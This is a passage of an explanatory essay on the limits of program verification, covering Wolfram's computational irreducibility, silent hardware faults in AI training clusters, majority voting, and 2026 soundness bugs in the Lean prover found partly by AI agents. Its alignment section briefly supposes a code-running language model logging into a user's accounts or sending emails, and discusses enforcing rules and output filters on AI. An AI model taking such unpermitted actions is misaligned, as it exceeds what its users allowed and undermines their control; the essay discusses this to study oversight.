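As with `contrary`, someone can write a new `godel_program` for any improved version of A. This limits verification very little, because a sound checker can answer "don't know" about every such program and still approve a compiler.

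## Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Gödel's theorems rarely affect useful programs, but in his July 2026 essay on bugs, Wolfram argues that undecidability causes trouble in practice as well as in principle, even for very simple programs. He attributes this to computational irreducibility, which means that there is no faster way to find a program's result than to run it.

### Processes with and without shortcuts

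In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) explains shortcuts with a colony of bacteria that starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation. A slow program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2^n − 1 additions for n generations. A better program doubles the total n times. The fastest uses repeated squaring, which for 64 generations turns 2 into 4, then 16, then 256, and reaches 2^64 after six squarings. The slow program needs about 18 billion billion additions, so anyone with the fast program can predict its result long before it finishes.

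A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting its outcome. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says that predicting an irreducible process takes "almost as many steps" as the process itself. He says "almost" because a more complicated rule can do several steps at once, which speeds up the process a little.

Wolfram's best-known candidate for computational irreducibility is rule 30, one of 256 simple cellular automata. Each of these is a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule repeatedly turns into a new row, drawn below the last. In rule 30, a new cell's color depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors. The new cell is black if the upper-left cell is black and the other two are white, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from one black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose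 middle column looks like a series of coin tosses.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered money for answers to three questions about that column, including whether finding its nth cell takes at least n steps of work. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a hobbyist's website, all three questions were still open in October 2026, so nobody had proved that even this famous example is irreducible.

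### What is theorem and what is conjecture

Wolfram derives irreducibility from his broader Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost every process that is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other process can. A method of prediction is also a process, so it cannot be more sophisticated than the system it predicts. Wolfram concludes that it cannot systematically reach the outcome before the system does.

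Part of this rests on a theorem by Matthew Cook, who proved that rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. The principle goes further, because it also covers simple starting rows that nobody has chosen for the purpose. Wolfram describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. He says he has found "limited versions" of it, so it is a conjecture with some supporting cases.

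Even if the principle is true, it does not imply irreducibility without a further argument about speed. Universality concerns what a system can compute, not how quickly. A universal computer can run the slow bacteria program, but we can still predict the program's result with six squarings.

There is a theorem about speed, and its proof resembles that of the halting theorem. Suppose a function called `predict` takes a program and a number t, and works out whether the program, given t as input, will print "yes" within t steps. Suppose also that `predict` always finishes in fewer than t/2 steps. Then consider this program:

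```
spoiler(t):
    if predict(spoiler, t) is "yes":
        print "no"
    else:
        print "yes"
```

For large t, `spoiler` finishes within t steps, and it always does the opposite of what `predict` outputs. So no function can predict every program in half the time the program takes. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) uses this type of argument to claim that any Turing-complete computation "must be irreducible". That is true if it means every Turing-complete system has some runs without a shortcut, but the bacteria program shows that other runs have one.

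Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to make the idea more precise in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state must also compute something close to each earlier state, close enough that a very short calculation recovers the state itself. They prove that simulating such a process is the fastest way to compute its nth state. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reports that nobody had yet rigorously shown that rule 110 meets this definition. Irreducibility may also depend on how someone describes a problem, according to work cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

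Tabatabaei Ghomi compares several such definitions and concludes that they rule out only extreme kinds of prediction, such as predicting every case, infinitely far ahead, or with perfect precision. Scientists can work with much less demanding predictions. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room. Nobody can follow all its molecules, but a short formula relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that merging neighboring cells in cellular automata into larger ones turned some complicated rules into simple, predictable ones.

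Approximate prediction is less useful for software than for weather, because a forecast that is off by one degree is still good, while a program that returns 9 instead of 8 has failed. But as with the air in the room, someone can know one fact about a program for certain without following its details, and a specification usually covers only a few facts.

### Machines that almost add one

The machine that turns 7 into 9 has three states. Wolfram checked every machine of that size and found some that first fail at a larger input, including one that is right from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. He then checked about four billion machines with four states. More than nine million, or roughly one in 450, compute n + 1 correctly. One of the incorrect machines is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

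Wolfram found that the latest first failure among machines with s states is at input 2^(2(s−1)) − 1, at least for s = 2, 3 and 4, which gives 3, 15 and 63. These numbers are all 1s in binary, so adding one changes every digit.

Machines can break other specifications just as suddenly. One machine seems well behaved until it receives the input 42, which makes it use more and more tape forever. Another enters an infinite loop when given 151. A third seems to return only even numbers, but for 32 it returns 9.

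Some of these errors are easier to find than they look. The machine that first fails at 15 also fails on every sixteenth number after that, so testing 50 numbers drawn at random from a large range would expose the error about 96 percent of the time. The error is hard to catch only if the tester starts at zero and counts upward.

But Wolfram also argues that a failure can be as rare as anyone can imagine, and he is right. Here p can be any program:

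```
almost(n):
    run p for n steps
    if p stopped at exactly step n:
        return n + 2
    return n + 1
```

If p stops at step T, `almost` is wrong only when n is T. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With that machine as p, `almost` passes the first 47 million tests. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the one bad input.

The same program proves that Wolfram's formula cannot hold for every s. If it did, anyone could solve the halting problem by writing `almost` as a Turing machine, counting its states, and testing it on every input up to the number the formula gives. Each test would finish, because `almost` always stops, and together the tests would settle whether p ever stops. The same argument rules out any other formula a computer could calculate, so testers have no general rule for how many inputs they need to try.

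### A complicated pattern with a simple guarantee

Wolfram also studied three-color cellular automata that seem to double their input, eventually turning a block of n colored cells into 2n. Some of them first fail when n is 14, 24 or 32. Two that have never failed produce similar-looking tangled patterns.

One program takes about 7.16n steps to settle down, with fluctuations that look random. Wolfram ran it on inputs up to 100,000 and it was always right, but he has no argument that it always will be.

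The other takes about 9n steps, and Wolfram can show that it never fails. The complicated part of the pattern lies inside a white boundary, which he calls the rind. The automaton's rule only lets the rind stay in place or move left, so the complicated part can never spread. It could still keep changing forever if the rind stopped moving for good, which could happen only if one of the two colors inside the rind died out. But the cells inside follow a simpler rule, rule 122, from which Wolfram argues that once this color has appeared, it appears in every later row. So the rind keeps moving until the pattern settles.

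This argument does not give the number of steps for any particular n or the color of any particular cell along the way. Neither is needed, because the specification was only about the final number of colored cells. Wolfram found the argument by looking at the whole pattern and noticing the rind, and he could not have found it by timing more runs.

### Is a proof any better than running the program?

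Seventeen two-state machines correctly add one, and Wolfram has proved that they do so for every n. He wrote each machine's rules as axioms, and an automatic prover used these to build the induction on runs of 1s.

The prover could not do this for the machine that turns 7 into 9. A false statement has no proof, so the prover could have searched forever, but a few test runs reveal the error. Wolfram concludes that a proof has no "fundamental advantage" over running the machine, since either method may take unlimited effort.

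Running a machine is the better way to show that it is faulty, but it can never show that a machine is correct, because infinitely many inputs are still untested after a trillion right answers. A finite proof covers them all, as Wolfram says earlier in the same essay.

His example from number theory shows that a long run of successes can mislead. Every prime except 3 is either one more or two more than a multiple of 3. In a running count of the primes, there are always at least as many of the second kind as of the first until the 23,338,590,792nd prime, when the first kind becomes more numerous. Someone who had checked the first 23 billion primes and expected the pattern to continue would have been wrong, a mistake that no valid proof could have led to.

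Someone who doesn't know whether a program is correct can search for an error and a proof of correctness at the same time. If the program gives a wrong answer on some input, testing will eventually find it. If a proof exists, a systematic search will eventually find it. Both searches go on forever only if the program is correct but has no proof in the chosen theory, or if its only fault is that it never answers on some inputs and nobody can prove this. The existence of such programs doesn't make testing and proof search equivalent for all other programs.

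### A correct interpreter for unpredictable programs

Wolfram makes the even stronger claim that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything "computationally significant". He reasons that nobody would need to run a program whose behavior they could completely foresee.

But people can prove that a program has a property without being able to predict its output. Suppose a librarian has a proof that a sorting program always puts names in alphabetical order. The librarian still has to run the program to find out which name comes first in next week's list, but can trust that the list will be in the right order.

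An interpreter is a more serious counterexample, because it can run irreducible computations. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Suppose a small language has counters, which hold whole numbers, and just three instructions:

- Add 1 to a counter.
- Subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is 0.
- Jump to a given line if a counter is 0, and otherwise go on to the next line.

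In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that programs of roughly this kind can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, even with only two counters. One such program could compute rule 30, and another could search for a contradiction in set theory.

The interpreter stores the counters and the current line number. It repeatedly looks up the current line and carries out its instruction. Its specification, which also serves as the invariant, is that its counters and line number always match those in the language's definition. The invariant is true at the start, and there are only three cases to check, one for each instruction. If the interpreter handles each instruction correctly, the invariant stays true after every step, so the interpreter is correct for every program and input, however long the program runs.

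The proof uses an invariant, which covers every step at once, so it doesn't get longer if the interpreted program runs for a billion steps or is impossible to predict. Wolfram says that proofs about an irreducible process inevitably get longer as they cover more steps. That may be true of a proof that the billionth cell of a column is black, but it isn't true of a proof that uses an invariant.

Practical interpreters are harder to verify than the one in this example, which does little more than repeat the language's definition. They may store counters in 32 bits, for example, or translate several instructions at once into faster code. Each such difference from the definition can introduce errors, so a proof has to show that the faster version still gives the results the definition requires. The verified compilers and the interpreter for part of Python are real programs with proofs of this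 kind.

Wolfram could also reply that "complete" means covering everything a program will ever do. He writes that no finite summary can capture everything about an irreducible process. If a summary has to let people look up any result without computing it, he is right by the definition of irreducibility. But proving a program correct requires far less than that. The interpreter's users want it to follow the language, and it is possible to prove that it does.

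Irreducibility does matter for other guarantees, such as one that a particular interpreted program will never print "yes". The proof about the interpreter doesn't help much with this, because it only shows that the interpreter will print whatever the program specifies. The guarantee would need a separate proof about the program, which may not exist.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram has his own account of why proofs are possible. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says an irreducible system always has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", facts that people can establish with limited effort. In his essay on bugs, he describes proofs as a way to use these pockets. If the desired property lies in a pocket, the program may be guaranteed to have it. This position is much more moderate than his claim about computationally significant programs, and it fits the evidence better.

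Cellular automata contain many pockets of reducibility. In *What Is Ruliology?*, Wolfram mentions rule 73, which makes a complicated pattern from one black cell, but the black cells appear only in blocks of odd length. For rule 30, MathWorld reports that Erica Jen proved in 1990 that no two neighboring columns, taken together as a sequence of pairs, ever settle into a repeating pattern. Whether the middle column alone ever starts to repeat is one of the unsolved prize questions. The two properties look almost the same, but only the first has a proof, so we can't assume that a property we care about will be in a pocket.

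Programmers can usually reject a design whose safety they can't prove and choose another, while scientists have to take nature as they find it. Wolfram recommends languages whose basic operations people can understand, so that most of the irreducible work happens inside those operations and the program itself stays short. He also recommends looking at what a program does inside, not only at its results, as he did when he noticed the rind.

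Wolfram found his machines for adding one by listing every possible machine and keeping those that seemed to work, rather than by designing them. This is a good way to find machines that are right by accident for a while. Most software has a designer with reasons for each part. Wolfram acknowledges that the bugs in such software very often come from ordinary human slips, like counting one too many, and that modern AI is good at finding them. His company's half a million bugs are therefore weak evidence for irreducibility, since many may have nothing to do with it.

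### Neural networks and AI alignment

Neural networks resemble Wolfram's machines more closely. Training adjusts a network until it does well on many examples, but nobody writes down why each part works. Wolfram thinks that training puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to satisfy the goals people set, and almost never produces a mechanism people can understand. He compares trained networks to trained wild animals and doubts that anyone can be sure of anything about the networks.

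The comparison with Wolfram's add-one machines supports part of this. A machine that passes every test from 0 to 14 can fail at 15, and a network that behaves well on its training examples can behave badly on a new one. Unless we understand something about how the network works, its past behavior is only statistical evidence of how it will behave on new inputs.

People can still be sure of some things. For example, Melo and colleagues propose a filter that checks each output, and this works no matter how strange the network that produced it.

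In *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram also describes training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. Given the top half of a pattern, the network had to predict the rest. It did well on simple patterns but usually got the details wrong on complicated ones. Irreducibility would lead one to expect this, although one small network cannot show that no shortcut exists. But a network that helps with verification needs to find a proof, not predict every detail. Wolfram expects AI to be useful for finding some kinds of reducibility, and Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are a large-scale example.

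Wolfram has also applied irreducibility to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* reproduces part of an interview in which Joe Walker suggested that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed, but the reasons he gave were mostly about people. He said that different people and cultures want different things, and that ethical questions are hard to separate from one another. These may be good reasons, but they don't depend on irreducibility and would still apply if every program were easy to predict.

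Wolfram used irreducibility to argue that any set of rules for AI systems will have consequences nobody expected. He suggested writing a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", and letting people choose among them. A reader replied that this leaves out the technical half of the problem, which is how to make sure an AI follows the principles people choose.

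Irreducibility is a good reason to expect surprises from an AI that follows such rules, since the rules leave most of its behavior open, but it does little to show that no rule can hold. Wolfram worried that a language model allowed to run code on his computer might log into his accounts or send emails, and he considered forbidding it to modify any files. An operating system can enforce that rule without predicting what the model will write. Wolfram did not deny this, but he objected that the rule would also stop the model from doing many useful things.

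## Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and hardware faults

An operating system can enforce a rule about files only if the computer it runs on carries out its instructions. People who cite Heisenberg against software verification doubt that anyone can count on this, because nobody can know the exact state of the particles in a computer.

### What the principle limits

The uncertainty principle is usually written as

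Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2.

Here Δx is the spread (standard deviation) of a particle's position, Δp is the spread of its momentum, and ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Suppose physicists prepare many particles in the same way, then measure the positions of half of them and the momenta of the rest. The product of the two spreads is never less than ħ/2. Better instruments can't get below this limit, because no particle can be in a state with both a sharp position and a sharp momentum.

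The limit matters for electrons but hardly at all for larger things. If an electron's position has a spread of 10 nanometers, its velocity has a spread of at least 5.8 kilometers per second. For a milligram grain of sand whose position has a spread of one nanometer, the minimum velocity spread is so small that something moving at that speed would take about 60 years to cross an atom.

None of this affects whether a program is correct. A program is a mathematical object, and the proof about the add-one machine uses only the machine's rules and induction. The same proof would apply to a person following the rules with pencil and paper.

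The principle could still matter for the physical computer, but engineers store bits in a way that makes it almost irrelevant. A typical memory cell holds a 1 as a charge of tens of thousands of electrons and a 0 as the lack of that charge. To read the cell, a circuit only has to detect whether the charge is above or below a halfway point, which doesn't require measuring the position or momentum of any one electron.

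Circuits also keep restoring their bits. Suppose a circuit represents 1 as one volt and 0 as zero volts, and noise lowers a 1 to 0.9 volts. The next part of the circuit treats this as a 1 and outputs almost one volt, so small disturbances don't build up over billions of steps. Charge slowly leaks out of memory cells, so the memory reads and rewrites each cell many times a second.

Quantum effects cause engineers problems such as electrons leaking through very thin insulating layers, which makes it harder to shrink transistors. But these effects affect how often a circuit fails, not what anyone can prove about a program. Wide margins make a wrong bit rare but not impossible, so claim (e), that no physical run is certain to follow its program, is true.

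### Heisenbugs and Ziv's principle

Programmers call a bug a "heisenbug" if it disappears when they try to study it. Suppose a bakery has two tills that share a count of loaves, and one loaf is left. Both tills read the count at almost the same moment, so both sell the loaf. To find out why, a programmer adds a line of code that logs every sale. The extra line slows one till slightly, so the tills no longer read the count so close together, and the bug seems to have gone.

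A heisenbug is a bug that changes or disappears when someone tries to study it. The name is a pun on Heisenberg, but it refers to the observer effect, in which measuring something can change it. The uncertainty principle instead limits how small the spreads in a particle's position and momentum can both be, even if nobody has disturbed the particle. Heisenbugs have an ordinary cause, usually timing. A proof avoids the problem because reading a program's text doesn't change its timing, so someone who considers every order in which the program's parts could act will find the bug.

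Faulty hardware can behave in the same way. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI training) that had silently produced wrong results at the Chinese company ByteDance. When they added code to record intermediate results on two of the GPUs, the error rates fell. They suggest that the extra code changed the chips' timing enough to hide the fault.

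Hadar Ziv, Debra Richardson and René Klösch borrowed Heisenberg's term for their "uncertainty principle in software engineering". As *Uncertainty is inevitable* quotes it, the principle is that uncertainty is "inherent and inevitable in software development processes and products". This is a sensible observation about projects, since customers change their minds and testers don't know how many bugs remain. But it is only an analogy to Heisenberg's principle, because it doesn't involve a pair of quantities or set a minimum uncertainty. People can also often remove a particular uncertainty by asking. For example, one conversation with the baker would settle whether the ticket display needs a fourth digit.

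### How often hardware goes wrong

Cosmic rays are the best-known cause of hardware errors. They produce showers of particles in the atmosphere, and one of these can release enough charge in a chip to flip a bit. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. A single flipped bit would explain the error, since 4,096 is 2^12. People usually blame a cosmic ray, but nobody could confirm it. According to Meta (2025), engineers had reduced faults of this general kind to about one per million devices.

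In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells could flip bits in neighboring rows in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Attackers can use this technique, known as Rowhammer, to change memory that their program has no permission to write. A proof that an operating system keeps programs apart normally assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, so the proof does not rule out this attack.

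The most common of these faults in large data centers is a processor that calculates incorrectly. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is a unit on a chip that carries out instructions, and these cores occasionally gave wrong results while seeming to work normally. Engineers had generally assumed that a broken processor would crash. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) explains why such errors escape notice. Chips usually protect their built-in memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let a circuit detect and repair a flipped bit, but most arithmetic units have little or no such protection because it would slow them down.

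Google has since published more detailed figures. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that the makers' tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million silently give wrong results. Across 11 types of machine, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Meta's figure is also about one device in a thousand.

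A faulty chip doesn't fail on every calculation. Mitra and colleagues found that a typical faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For faulty AI chips the figure was 916,000. A fleet of 100,000 processors with 100 typical faulty ones would produce a wrong output about every 12 hours until someone removed them.

These rates are high compared with the aircraft standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same rough calculation, a processor picked at random from the fleet would average about 820 wrong outputs in a billion hours. Many of them might do no harm, but the standard would still be hard to meet on one ordinary processor, even with a perfect program.

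### AI training clusters

A training run can use tens of thousands of GPUs for months, so even rare faults happen regularly. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Meta attributed about 1.4 percent of the failures to silent errors, or roughly one every eight days. Google has reported a silent error every week or two in its own clusters.

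*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) gives newer figures for Meta's largest cluster. Training was interrupted once per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later improvements raised the interval to more than 54,000. At that rate, a job on a million GPUs, the cluster's planned size, would stop about every three minutes. These figures include interruptions of every kind but exclude silent errors that never stopped a run.

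Silent errors can change the model that training produces. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty and compared them with models trained on healthy machines. Most individual errors were small, but some models ended up with different weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training on some machines also showed sudden jumps in the loss, which measures how badly a model does on its training task.

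Tracing such a problem to a chip can take a long time. At ByteDance, engineers restarted one training run ten times from the same saved point. The loss jumped in some runs but not others, and at different steps each time, which a bug in the code would be unlikely to cause. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of the faulty GPUs, partly because many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Testing chips before installing them is not enough, since about 40 percent of the cases appeared around a year after installation.

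Checks added to the training software can catch many hardware faults, but not all of them. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports deliberately introducing faults while training two small language models. The checks caught 71 percent of the faults in one model and 63 percent in the other. In the first model, they caught 86 percent of the faults that changed 100,000 numbers but only 43 percent of those that changed ten.

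### Three copies and a majority vote

One commenter feared that a flipped bit could turn a friendly AI into a paperclip maker, and was right that a proof about the program would not rule this out. Engineers can make such a failure much less likely through redundancy, which means doing the same work more than once and comparing the results.

Suppose three computers do the same calculation and a circuit called a voter outputs whatever answer at least two of them give. Each computer fails with probability p, and the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong in two ways:

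- Exactly two computers fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p).
- All three fail, with probability p³.

Adding these gives

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 10^−4, the probability that a three-computer system fails is about 3 × 10^−8, more than 3,000 times lower than for one computer. With five computers, three would have to fail, and the probability drops to about 10p³, or 10^−11. But it never reaches zero, however many computers there are, unless p is zero.

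The voter can fail too. If it fails once in a million calculations, the whole system fails about that often, and the three computers' failure rate of 3 × 10^−8 hardly matters. Redundancy is also expensive. Meta describes a cheaper approach for AI training, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps and training halts if the results differ. Two copies are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to determine which copy is right.

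Comparing machines' results can reveal faulty hardware only if healthy machines agree exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. ByteDance therefore fixed the order of its calculations, so that any difference between two copies pointed to faulty hardware. This barely slowed the calculations. Its system for finding bad GPUs this way has dealt with 40 incidents.

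### When the copies fail together

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the computers fail independently. Computers that share a power supply, a cooling system or a chip design can fail together. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to have a design flaw that made it divide certain numbers incorrectly. Three flawed Pentiums would have produced the same wrong answer, and the voter would have passed it on.

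Even a rare shared cause can outweigh independent failures. If p is still 10^−4 but one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three computers, they fail together with probability 10^−6, more than 30 times the 3 × 10^−8 from the formula. Adding a fourth or fifth computer with the same weakness would not reduce that probability.

Running a program three times on one chip is cheaper than using three chips, but it provides much weaker evidence that the result is correct. Mitra and colleagues found that bad chips tend to fail repeatedly, so a chip that gets a calculation wrong once may well get it wrong again. Repeating the run works better against errors caused by cosmic rays, which are unlikely to strike the same place three times.

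Voting also does not protect against errors in the program. Three perfect computers running Wolfram's faulty machine would all turn 7 into 9. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two navigation computers with the same software, one as a backup. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because a number was too large for the 16 bits the software allowed for it, and the rocket was lost. A proof can rule out the error that all the copies share, while redundancy makes separate hardware faults less likely to spoil the result.

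### Proving software correct under a fault model

Most correctness proofs assume that the hardware, which is part of the trusted base, always works. Programmers can instead make a weaker assumption, called a fault model, that specifies exactly which faults may happen and how many. They then prove that the program meets its specification in every run whose faults stay within the model.

For example, the bakery program could store three copies of x. At regular intervals it takes the majority value and writes it back to all three. The fault model is that at most one copy changes between one repair and the next, and that the processor itself works. The invariant is that at least two copies are right:

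- **Start.** All three copies are right.
- **Between repairs.** A fault can spoil at most one copy, which leaves two.
- **Repair.** The two good copies outvote the bad one, so all three are right again.

The program's own updates to x write the same new value to every copy, so they also preserve the invariant. The proof covers a run with a million faults, as long as faults change at most one copy between consecutive repairs.

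How often the hardware breaks that condition has to be measured. Suppose each of the three copies has a probability p of changing in a day, independently of the others. With one repair a day, the daily chance of losing the right value is about 3p². With k repairs a day, the chance in each interval is about 3(p/k)², so the daily chance is about 3p²/k. Hourly repairs therefore make the loss about 24 times less likely than daily repairs do.

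This separation also partly answers Goertzel's worry that a revision of physics might invalidate a safety proof. New physics could show that a fault model describes real computers poorly, but it could not change what follows from the model.

A proof is therefore only as useful as its fault model is realistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that when researchers simulated defects throughout a GPU, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, so it is risky to assume that a fault flips only one bit, the case that error-correcting codes handle well. The bakery's fault model is safer here because it lets a fault change any number of bits in one copy. It still assumes that the processor counts the votes correctly, even though the arithmetic units are among the least protected parts of a chip.

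A faulty computer can also send different answers to different computers. Suppose three computers have to agree on the value of x by exchanging messages, and a faulty one sends 5 to one neighbor and 6 to the other. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved around 1980 that guaranteeing agreement despite one such fault takes at least four computers, unless the computers can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures.

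## Errors that remain in proved software

Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything a correctness proof assumes without proving. It normally includes the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the runtime (support code that does jobs such as reserving memory while a program runs). A guarantee about software also depends on the specification, a description of the program's surroundings, and how much of the code the proof covers. All of these have failed in practice.

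### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that if n is at least 3, no whole numbers a, b and c above zero satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts the text as a meaningful statement. This particular error would do little harm, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and eventually find out why.

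A formal statement that misstates the intended claim is more dangerous if it is true and easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture by replacing an equation with a subtraction. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it was a valid proof of the statement in the file. In ordinary arithmetic, 3 and 3 added up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis checked, which was 6.

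The description of a program's surroundings can be wrong too. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and exchange messages. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code. A proof might assume, for example, that each message arrives at most once, although many networks sometimes deliver a message twice. CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC processor was a similar error. Testing the assumptions can reveal such errors, but rereading the proof does not.

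### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

A theorem about lean-zip guarantees that compressing a file never loses data. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged, though lean-zip has further proofs about the steps of the compression method. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker can send it any data to decompress.

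*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Kiran Gopinathan set a Claude agent to attack a program verified in Lean. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

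One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the computer had, and it crashed. The standard unzip program checks the number first.

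The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It did this sum in 64 bits, where 2^64 wraps around to 0. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a program. A 156-byte archive could also trigger this bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It is the same mistake as letting the sum from 1 to n wrap around in 32 bits, and a proof about the runtime would have exposed it.

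### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published another case in which the runtime did not do what the proofs assumed. Lean can calculate a function's value by working through its logical definition, or it can compile the function, run it and accept the answer as an extra axiom. The second way is faster, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

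Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting a piece out of a text whose definition and compiled code disagreed. When asked for one byte at an extremely high position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. A few more lines derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines.

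The kernel reasoned correctly from a false axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included the extra axiom about the compiled code, so a careful reader would have had a warning. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

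The most serious failure of 2026 was in Lean's kernel itself. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, one of the creators of CakeML, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did nanoda, a separately written checker.

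*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean's users can define new kinds of data, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a definition like this into a simpler one. The translation left out any parameter that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked what was in it. Kumar's file had an invalid expression there, which made it possible to prove anything. The part of Lean that normally reads users' files would have caught the expression, but the file sent its definition straight to the kernel.

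nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions take one field out of a record, much as someone might look up the price on a receipt. nanoda did not check that the record was of the kind the expression named. Kumar's invalid expression was of exactly this type, so Lean's kernel never looked at it and nanoda looked but let it through. nanoda's maintainers had already fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's, and the file passed only because it went through an older version. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

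On July 28 Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of an obviously false statement and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and Lean's release notes (2026) date the corrected version to the same day.

Two days later, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also fails to start. But soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a specialized AI model to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught every mistake the model found.

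Selsam's models then found three more ways to prove a falsehood, which Lean's notes for its September release (2026) describe:

- The kernel has a test for whether two expressions are equal. It never wrongly answers yes, but it sometimes misses an equality. After finding that A equals B and B equals C, the kernel stored the conclusion that A equals C, even if its own test would have answered no. The answer to a question therefore depended on what the kernel had checked earlier, and an OpenAI agent built two false proofs out of this. nanoda rejected both.
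- The kernel skipped a safety check when it could not work out what kind of thing an expression was. nanoda accepted this false proof too.
- Lean's runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, and it kept the count in 32 bits. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a file could make the count wrap around, so that the runtime reused memory the kernel still needed. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

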